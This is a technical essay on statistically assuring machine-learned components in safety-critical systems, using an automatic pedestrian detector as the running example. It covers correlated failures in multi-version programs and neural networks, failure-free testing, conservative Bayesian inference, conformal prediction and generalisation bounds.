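With hard demands, the second and third networks each reduce misses by a factor of about three. If failures were independent, each would reduce them by a factor of 10,000. Majority voting among three networks removes little more than a quarter of the misses, and on some inputs it can increase them. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, a majority of three fails on an input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which exceeds θ when θ is above one-half. If 80 per cent of networks miss people with umbrellas at dusk, a three-way vote will miss them about 90 per cent of the time.

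If the two channels detect different nonexistent obstacles, a system that brakes when either one reports an obstacle has up to twice as many false alarms as one channel alone.

### Experiments with independently written programs

When Eckhardt and Lee published their model in January 1985, they had little data on how often programs fail together. The best-known evidence followed in 1986, when Knight and Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar echoes to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

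They then ran every program on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of tests. If the programs had failed independently, then given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on about 126 of the tests. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 tests, and eight failed on two of them.

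The students had made the same mistakes in geometry without copying from each other, and many of the programs that failed together came from different universities. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which the variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula represents. They warned that the result came from a single application and did not show that N-version programming never works.

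Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Using 23 language models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the same kind of acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the failures came from one mistake, in which the program computed the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

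Redundancy still helped: across every possible group of three programs, majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times on its own. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members shared a fault and outvoted the third.

### How much neural networks' errors overlap

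Neural networks may have more in common than programmers do, since developers often train them on the same public images or start from the same pretrained parameters. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several types of model on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other types, which included logistic regression and decision-tree methods. The pattern is more informative than the exact values, because they used only 2,000 training and 500 test images and did not try to make the models accurate. Correlations were more widespread among language models classifying financial news, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' similar architecture.

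Nagao and Machida (2026) studied a case closer to the pedestrian example in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They compared seven object detectors on 2,000 images from a car in a driving simulator. They counted missed objects and false detections as errors, and measured how often both detectors in a pair made the same error. The table gives three of their 21 pairs. Its second and fourth columns are calculated from the published rates at which both detectors, or at least one of them, were wrong.

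| Pair of detectors | Average error rate of the two | Errors that both made | Share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 18.8% | 14.5% | 77% |
| YOLOv8n and RetinaNet | 16.9% | 10.0% | 59% |
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | 7.1% | 36% |

The first two detectors, which are versions of the same design, shared about three-quarters of their errors. FCOS and SSD differ more, and their overlap was half as large. They still had 7.1 per cent of errors in common, whereas independence would have given less than 4 per cent. The illustrative 30 per cent overlap between the two camera channels is therefore optimistic compared with any of these pairs, although networks accurate enough to meet a limit of one miss in 10,000 might overlap more or less.

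### Different architectures, sensors and methods

Nagao and Machida also compared extra models with extra cameras. One detector using one camera was wrong on 19.4 per cent of objects. With four more cameras, placed up to 60 centimetres to either side, the errors common to all five views fell to 9.7 per cent. Adding one detector of a different design instead, with no extra camera, reduced common errors to 9.6 per cent. With five different detectors and a single camera, common errors fell to 4.4 per cent.

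That last figure is an upper limit for any voting rule, since no rule can recover an answer that every detector got wrong. Real rules do worse because they have no sure way to identify which detector is right. Mean average precision is a standard score for object detectors that runs from 0 to 1. The best result in the main comparison was 0.609, achieved by keeping each object that at least two of four detectors had found. The best single detector scored 0.588, and requiring all five detectors to agree gave 0.410. The detectors' errors differed enough to allow a large improvement, but simple voting achieved little of it.

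A different kind of sensor could separate the failures further. The relevant theory is Littlewood and Miller's extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model, which *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies to neural networks. Each development method has its own difficulty function, so an input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B. The probability that both fail becomes

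P(both fail) = μ_A · μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Deliberately different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But for two channels that each fail with probability 10⁻⁴, a negative covariance can at best lower the probability that both fail from 10⁻⁸ to zero, while a positive one can raise it to 10⁻⁴. So in practice, the designer's main task is to avoid a positive covariance.

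Radar supplies its own signal, so darkness should affect it much less than it affects a camera. But a person who steps out from behind a parked van is hidden from both sensors until the last moment. A designer can use the physics of the sensors to choose which demands to examine, but would have to measure how often both sensors fail on the same demand.

How a system combines its sensors also affects which errors it makes. In SMIRK, the car brakes only if the radar detects an object and the camera component then recognises a pedestrian. This helps prevent braking for false detections, but if the camera component misses a pedestrian, the car won't brake even if the radar has detected them. To reduce misses, either sensor would have to be able to trigger the brake alone.

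Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, describe several forms of redundancy for learned components. They note that a hard demand is likely to make both channels of a two-channel system fail, and that engineers still lack an established way to derive each channel's required reliability from that of the whole system. One option is a simplex architecture, in which a main classifier hands over to a safer one, simple enough to verify formally, whenever its confidence is low. The two classifiers use different methods, but the handover depends on the main classifier's confidence. If the main classifier confidently labels a person under an umbrella as a road sign, the safer classifier is not used and the error goes uncorrected.

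### Using disagreement to choose models and flag inputs

Disagreement between networks can help developers decide which one to use. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, assume that good decision rules resemble one another while bad ones differ in many ways. They train several networks and define a set of inputs that may go beyond the training data. For each pair of networks, a verification tool searches that whole set for the largest difference between their outputs. They then discard the quarter of the networks that differ most from the others on average, and repeat the process with the rest.

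This method successfully ranked networks on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and controlling internet congestion. Its central assumption fails when all the networks share a wrong rule. If every network learned to recognise pedestrians by the reflective vests in the training images, they could all miss people without vests and still agree closely. If one network had instead learned to recognise the human figure, it would differ most from the others, and the method would discard it.

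Developers can also try to remove the disagreement. Haghighat and colleagues look for regions where two models conflict, use validation data to reconcile their predictions, and then train one interpretable model to reproduce the reconciled predictions. The result is more consistent, but the method needs enough correctly labelled validation examples in each region, and these are scarce for rare situations.

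In service, disagreement between models can be a sign that an input is difficult. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) also compares predictions under small random changes to the input, since a prediction that changes may be unreliable too. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several networks and referring a case to a human expert when too few agree. This improved both accuracy and consistency on the cases the networks still decided.

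The approach misses any error that all the networks make in the same way. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, two networks disagreed on 16.0 per cent of images, and each was wrong on 24.1 per cent. Between one-third and two-thirds of each network's errors would have raised no warning, depending on how often both networks were wrong but chose different labels. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the rate of disagreement roughly equals the error rate if the networks' combined confidence matches their accuracy. That rule would have underestimated the error rate of these ImageNet networks by a third.

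A warning is useful only if the system has something safe to do when it receives one. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway control system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. The flap control of the Airbus A310 disconnected when its two programs differed for a sustained period, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. A car that may have a pedestrian two seconds ahead has no such safe fallback. It can't consult an expert in that time, and either braking for a false detection or failing to brake for a person can be fatal.

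## What testing can show without trusting the inductive bias

A held-out test can put an upper limit on a learned component's probability of failure on demand (pfd) without any assumption about how the component generalises. The component must stay fixed, and the test inputs must be independent draws from the operational profile. The argument uses only the number of failures, so it applies to a neural network, a lookup table or a hand-written program. If a network's inductive bias suits the task badly, the network fails more tests.

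### How many demands without a failure

Suppose a component's true pfd is p. It answers one random demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who will accept only a small chance δ of passing a component with a pfd of p or worse needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

For the pedestrian detector's limit of one miss in 10,000 and δ = 0.05, which engineers call 95 per cent confidence, n is 29,956.

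| Limit on the pfd | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

The confidence level describes how reliable the test is, not how likely a detector that passes is to meet the limit. A detector exactly at the limit passes one time in twenty, and worse detectors pass less often. Developers lose this protection against unreliable detectors if they keep retraining until a network passes. If 20 networks are exactly at the limit and each is tested on fresh demands, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes.

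The condition on the test inputs is harder to meet than it looks from the arithmetic, and SMIRK's grid of simulated scenes does not meet it. The labels also matter, because if the people who label the recordings overlook the same pedestrian as the detector, that encounter is never counted as a demand.

### What one failure costs

If the engineer allows one failure, the chance of seeing at most one must be no more than δ:

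(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ δ.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the general formula for a test that permits k failures. For the detector, permitting one failure raises the required number of demands from 29,956 to about 47,400, and permitting two raises it to about 63,000.

The engineer has to choose the permitted number of failures in advance. If the engineer plans for none, sees one, and extends the test to 47,400 demands, a detector exactly at the limit has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, because it can pass either the original test or the extended one.

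The longer test is often worthwhile because a good detector can fail the shorter one by chance. A detector with a pfd of one in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 29,956 demands. With 47,400 demands and one permitted failure, its chance of rejection drops to 8 per cent.

### Why video frames are not independent tests

Errors on successive images tend to occur together, so the images in a video are not independent tests. At SMIRK's rate of ten images a second, 29,956 images take 50 minutes to record. If each image counted as a separate test, 50 minutes of video of a few dozen pedestrians could appear to establish that the error rate is below one in 10,000.

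*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains why software failures cluster in this way. A system's inputs follow a path through the space of possible inputs, and a path that enters a region where the software fails tends to stay there for a while. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make another failure more likely.

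Their model has two unknowns: the overall probability x that an execution fails, and the probability λ that an execution fails if the previous one failed. When x is small, the chance of n successes in a row is roughly e^(−nx(1 − λ)), so the required number of failure-free executions grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). If the detector's failures come in runs averaging five images, λ is 0.8 and the engineer needs about 150,000 images instead of 30,000.

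Counting whole encounters removes much of this dependence, but some remains among encounters recorded on the same street in the same winter.

Salako and Zhao found scenarios in which uncertainty about λ should leave an assessor less confident after a failure-free test than after one with some failures. This can happen because, if λ is close to 1, a system with a high failure rate may fail in rare but very long runs. A long failure-free record is then weak evidence that the failure rate is low, whereas a few isolated failures would make such runs less plausible. In other scenarios, assuming independence did not harm a conservative claim.

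### The limits of ultra-high reliability testing

Aviation engineers encountered the problem in the table's last row decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take an average of 114 years.

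Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input. If a system receives one input a month in service and a tester can check each in a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 16 days of testing. The pedestrian detector partly fits this exception, because computers can replay recorded encounters. A thousand computers could replay three billion half-second encounters in about 17 days, but someone would first have to record that many independent encounters and establish the right answer for each.

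Repairing faults as they appear does not avoid the problem. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose developers fixed a fault after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. The usual repair for a learned component is retraining, which resets the count of failure-free demands to zero.

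Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a failure-free record implies for the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the probability of at least s more failure-free hours is

t / (t + s).

The chance that the system will run without failure for as long again is therefore only one-half. For even odds of 10⁹ failure-free hours, this observer would need to have seen 10⁹ already. The requirement is still not excessive, because by their estimate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

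Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car does no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the same rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

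On a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before mass use. A large fleet can establish a record afterwards, but its passengers and other road users bear the risk in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its environment changes. Strigini agrees that this is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because a claim that fails under ideal conditions is overoptimistic under real ones.

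According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest integrity level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Adding prior confidence conservatively

Developers have other evidence about a car before it goes on the road, so one response to these limits is to combine the test results with that evidence. Bayesian inference can do this, but it needs a prior probability for every possible pfd. An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior, and when testing produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that prior.

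Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for self-driving cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design target ε, which is stricter than the required limit p. The assessor also states the lowest failure rate that is technically possible. The method considers every prior that fits these statements and uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

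If the test produces no failures, the worst prior allows only two values. It puts probability θ on ε and the rest just above p, so the component is either no better than its target or barely unacceptable. After n failure-free demands, the assessor's confidence that the limit holds is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the pedestrian detector's design target is one miss in 100,000. The table gives the number of failure-free demands the assessor would need for 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is within the limit of one in 10,000.

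| Prior confidence that the detector meets its design target | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the number of demands needed by almost three-quarters from the classical 29,956, while weak confidence increases it. For Kalra and Paddock's fatality rate, a 90 per cent prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers reduces the required mileage from 275 million to 69 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that such prior confidence could make the required mileage feasible, although each software version would still need some road testing.

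A failure increases the required testing much more here than in the classical calculation. Suppose the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence and assumes the miss rate is at least one in a billion. One miss then raises the number of demands required from 8,300 to about 123,000. This is because the worst prior now places the 90 per cent on a nearly perfect detector, and a single miss is strong evidence against such a detector.

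The weak point is the source of the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues' main example is a safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which can be simple enough to avoid machine learning and be verified conventionally. For hand-written software, some assessors go further and assign a probability to the program having no faults. In a 2020 safety framework for deep networks, Zhao and colleagues adapted this idea and proposed that careful development could justify some confidence that a network has no avoidable error. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, considered perfection unlikely for real applications because failures of learned models are too easy to find.

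An assessor could instead base the prior on how the network was trained, or on bounds calculated from the training data. Confidence from either source depends partly on how well the network's inductive bias suits the task, so the final claim does too. Testing can reduce this dependence only slowly. Strigini writes that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can have beforehand.

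Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They derive the worst-case probability that software will operate without failure in future, which a decision-maker may find easier to use than confidence in a failure rate.

### From the average to an untested input

These calculations all concern the average over the operational profile, which can hide a rare group that the detector always misses. Suppose an engineer wants to show the same limit of one in 10,000 within a region that contributes one demand in 100,000. A random test of 29,956 demands has a 74 per cent chance of containing none from that region. Collecting 29,956 demands from the region by random sampling would take about three billion demands overall. Staging encounters in the region would take far less testing, but the engineer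 must know that the region matters and must reproduce its natural mix of people and conditions.

Random sampling cannot establish whether the network is right about a particular untested image, however many other images are tested. Like the learner, the assessor has right answers for some inputs and must make a claim about another. Agreement with the test results cannot settle that claim, so the assessor also needs an inductive assumption. The assessor should state this assumption and, if possible, choose one that differs from the network's own bias, because an assessor who generalises in the same way as the network will be wrong about the same inputs.

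### Dividing the input space into cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, make such assumptions explicit. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the network's error rate in each, and add up the results:

probability of misclassification = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ.

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the network's error rate in that cell. If the cells and both sets of numbers were correct, the sum would equal the pfd. The assessor estimates Opᵢ by fitting a smooth density to operational data, which need no labels. To estimate λᵢ, the assessor generates random inputs inside the cell and counts how often the network's answer differs from the cell's correct answer. Checking only whether the network's answers agree with each other would not be enough, because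 a classifier that always answers "dog" is consistent even when it is wrong.

The method relies on a smoothness assumption called r-separation, which says that any two inputs with different right answers are at least 2r apart. If a cell's radius is less than r, every input inside it has the same right answer, so one labelled example gives the right answer for the whole cell. Zhao and colleagues estimate r from the distances between differently labelled examples. Like the constant L in the earlier smoothness calculation, r remains an assumption that no finite dataset can prove.

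For cells without any labelled example, the method further assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, and so takes its most common answer in the cell as the right one. Suppose the pedestrian with the umbrella falls in a cell with no labelled examples, and the detector answers "no pedestrian" throughout it. The method then treats "no pedestrian" as the right answer and estimates the cell's error rate as zero. In such cells the assessor relies on the network's inductive bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if the network performs very poorly in some regions, and suggest spending more on human labels there.

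Their results suggest that these assumptions matter. The first three datasets in the table consist of points on a square, and one of these datasets comes from a Siemens Mobility challenge. The last two datasets consist of small images.

| Dataset | Error on held-out test | Cell-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
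| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 8.53% | 23.4% |

On the sparse points, the cell-based estimate is almost ten times lower than the test error. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness on these simple tasks. The vote in empty cells is another likely cause, since the gap is largest where the data are sparse and more cells are empty. The method's 97.5 per cent upper bound for the Siemens data is also 0.49 per cent. This bound allows for random error in the estimates but not for a false assumption. When the estimate and the test error conflict, the held-out test deserves more weight if its inputs come from the operational profile.

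The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the researchers used a second network to compress each image to eight or 16 numbers and examined only the most probable cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. They suggest that an assessor could continue until the examined cells cover, say, 99 per cent of the operational profile, and assume that the network is always wrong in the rest. This assumption is suitably cautious, but the estimate could then not fall below 1 per cent, 100 times the pedestrian detector's limit.

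Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, later tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They also wrote safety-case templates that set out the argument for each step, so a reviewer can at least see where to object.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction has a component return a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right label with a chosen probability. In the National Academies committee's example, a classifier given photographs of a fox squirrel returns sets of various sizes that should contain the right label 99 per cent of the time.

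The pedestrian detector could use the method as follows:

1. Developers fix the network and collect n new demands from the operational profile, each with its right label.
2. For each demand they compute a score that is high when the network's output fits the right label badly, such as one minus its confidence in that label.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
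4. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than q.

If the new demand comes from the same profile, its score is equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 scores. The score is therefore at or below q with probability at least 1 − α, in which case the set contains the right label. Like the held-out test, this argument does not depend on the network's inductive bias.

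The inductive bias determines whether the prediction sets are useful. A poor network can meet the guarantee by returning both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" for almost every input. If the car brakes whenever the set includes "pedestrian", it will rarely fail to brake for someone, but it will brake constantly.

Strict limits again need a lot of data. With α = 0.0001 and fewer than 9,999 calibration demands, the position calculated in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the prediction set must always contain both labels. With exactly 9,999, q is the highest score. The guarantee then holds on average over possible calibration sets, but there is about a 37 per cent chance that the threshold from a particular calibration set excludes the right label at a rate above one in 10,000 demands. To be 95 per cent confident that the highest score keeps this rate within the limit, developers need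 29,956 calibration demands, the same number as in the failure-free test.

The guarantee is also an average over inputs. A safety engineer would prefer one that held for each input separately, whatever the distribution of the data. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that no method can provide this and still give useful predictions, except at inputs that recur with positive probability. For numerical predictions, the intervals would need infinite average length.

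To see why, suppose there are only two labels, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". For any image x, we can imagine a second world identical to ours except that the correct label is reversed for x and a tiny region around it. The region can be so small that the calibration data almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the method behaves the same way in both worlds. To meet its guarantee in both, it must include each label in its output for x with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 0.0001, it would have to return both labels for nearly every image.

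An engineer can avoid this result only by ruling out the second world, for example with a smoothness assumption, like r-separation, that very similar images have the same label.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues examined a compromise in which the guarantee must hold within every group that makes up at least a share s of the inputs, without the groups being named in advance. In essence, they found that no method can do much better than simply tightening the overall error rate from α to αs. For the detector to miss at most one in 10,000 within every group that accounts for at least one demand in 1,000, the overall limit would have to be one in ten million. A failure-free test of that limit takes about 30 million demands.

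Engineers can better protect groups that they name beforehand by calibrating a separate threshold for each one. For example, they could calibrate a threshold for wheelchair users on 29,956 demands involving only that group. They cannot do this for a group they have not recognised.

### A certification framework from 2026

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a way for regulators to certify learned components statistically, with an automatic emergency brake as the case study. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the component must withstand. The developer must then show that the component meets the limit, using the existing tools RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the network's internals. Dividing the work this way is sensible because how much risk to accept is a public decision, while measuring the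 risk is a technical task.

For the brake, the developer starts with images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian. RoMA adds random disturbances to each image, such as glare, lens scratches or sensor noise, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates the probability that a disturbance would push confidence in a wrong answer past a threshold. gRoMA averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

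The certificate therefore bounds how often a disturbance spoils a correct detection, not the pfd. The calculation excludes any pedestrian whom the network already misses in the undisturbed image. Levy and Perl also set their target at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation but compare it with a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 images an hour.

This method relies on the assessor's inductive assumption that the values are normally distributed. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 1,000 random values is typically a little more than three above it. The developer can check that the values look normal where there are data, but the certified probability comes from a part of the curve beyond the data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold if the values are not normal,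 and that random disturbances could miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures.

Levy and Perl calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of bounded values but gives no tighter a margin when failures are rare. A margin of t with a chance δ of error requires ln(1/δ)/(2t²) images. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or 500 million times as many as the failure-free test in the earlier table. They note that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give it, and the case study reports no measured failure rate.

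In experiments, the tools were accurate, but at a much coarser scale than the brake's certificate requires. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of exact counts and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of a language model with random typing errors, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44 per cent when the true figure was 94.61 per cent. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for a language model test, but it is 1.7 million times the failure probability that the certificate is supposed to establish.

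## What generalisation bounds add

A held-out test needs labelled demands that were not used in training. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a model's true error can exceed its error on the training data, so developers can calculate it from examples they already have. Low error on those examples is not independent evidence, so the bound adds a term to account for the learner's freedom to choose a function after seeing them. The size of this term depends on which functions the learner favoured beforehand, so it quantifies inductive bias.

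### Counting the functions a learner could return

Suppose a hypothesis class contains |H| functions, and the learner returns one that fits all n training examples, which are independent draws from one distribution. Call a function bad if its true error is above ε. As in a failure-free test, a bad function gets all n examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that at least one bad function in the class fits every example is therefore at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

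true error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If H contains a single function, ln|H| is zero and the formula gives the limit from a failure-free test of n demands. A held-out test is this special case, because developers fix the network before seeing the test data. The term ln|H| raises the limit to account for choosing the function after seeing the data.

Suppose the pedestrian detector correctly classifies a million training examples, and δ is 0.05. The table shows how the bound depends on the number of bits needed to pick out the trained model from the alternatives.

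| Model | Bits | Bound after a million examples | Examples needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, fixed before the data arrive | 0 | 0.0003% | 30,000 |
| A rule with five 16-bit thresholds | 80 | 0.0058% | 584,000 |
| A network with a 10,000-bit description | 10,000 | 0.69% | 69 million |
| Any network with a million 8-bit weights | 8,000,000 | 555% | 55 billion |

The last row includes every possible setting of the weights, so |H| is 2 to the power of eight million. The resulting bound on the error rate is above 5. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1.

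The third row is for a trained network that developers can compress. Before training, they fix a code that assigns a string of bits to each network. At most 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ networks can have a description of exactly 10,000 bits, so ln|H| falls to about 6,931 and the bound to 0.69 per cent. This bound is informative, but still about 70 times the detector's limit of one miss in 10,000. To meet the limit with a million examples, the description could be no longer than 139 bits, about the size of 17 letters of plain text. Each further bit would require another 6,931 examples.

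The developers must choose the code before they see the data. Otherwise they could give the trained network a one-bit codeword and calculate an almost perfect bound for any network. If compression changes some of the network's outputs, the bound applies to the compressed version, so they must install that version in the car.

### How a prior enters the bound

A code expresses a preference among functions by giving some shorter descriptions than others. A Bayesian prior expresses preferences more generally, by giving each function h a probability P(h). Developers can divide the permitted chance of error δ among the functions in proportion to P(h). Repeating the argument above for each function then replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)), so functions with higher prior probability get tighter bounds.

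The bound is valid for any prior, because the shares of δ never add up to more than δ. Wilson stresses that the prior need not be the one that the learner used, or even include the right function. A poor choice only makes the bound looser. If one engineer's code describes the detector in 10,000 bits and another's takes a million, the bounds are 0.69 per cent and 69 per cent. Both are valid, and the detector's true error could be far below either. A poor prior is more dangerous in conservative Bayesian inference, where an assessor with unjustified confidence in a detector can approve an unsafe one.

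When the network makes some training errors, Wilson's version of the bound is

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The square root makes the bound much looser at low error rates. With a 10,000-bit description and a million examples, this version adds 5.9 percentage points to the training error, while the simpler formula, which applies when the training error is zero, adds 0.69.

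PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one network to a probability distribution over networks. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Developers fix a prior distribution P before training and choose a second distribution, Q, afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of Q satisfies

kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

The error of Q is the average error of networks drawn at random from it. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. It is zero if the two are identical, and large if Q concentrates on networks that are improbable under P. The kl on the left is the same measure applied to two error rates. If the training error is zero, the true error is no larger than the right-hand side, so KL(Q‖P) takes the place of ln|H|.

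A wide Q can take fewer bits to describe than a single network, because developers don't have to specify each weight precisely if many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Older bounds depend on the complexity of the whole hypothesis class, whichever function the learner returns. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed why such bounds cannot explain the success of deep networks. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the real labels and once with random labels.

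A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100 per cent training accuracy with both real and random labels. It classified 85.75 per cent of test images correctly after training on real labels, but only 9.78 per cent after training on random labels, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. The researchers had not adjusted the training settings for the random labels, and training took longer by only a small factor.

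Both CIFAR-10 runs had the same architecture, number of examples and training error, so a bound that depends only on these must be the same for both. It must allow for 90 per cent error on the random labels, so it cannot usefully limit the error on the real ones. The same objection applies to uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when one example changes, whatever the labels are.

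Explicit measures against overfitting did not account for the difference either. Random cropping of the training images and a penalty on large weights together raised Inception's test accuracy on the real labels from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, so the network generalised well even without them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n inputs with d coordinates. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters.

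A bound based on description length does distinguish networks that fit random labels from networks that fit real ones. Most random labellings of 50,000 images in ten classes need about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces one cannot have a much shorter description. The bound's description-length term alone is then about 2.3 (ln 10 nats per image), which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be. Real labels are more compressible, so a network that fits them can have a much shorter description.

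### The first informative bounds for large networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used PAC-Bayes to calculate what they believed were the first informative bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They trained six networks, each with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, on 55,000 images to distinguish the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9.

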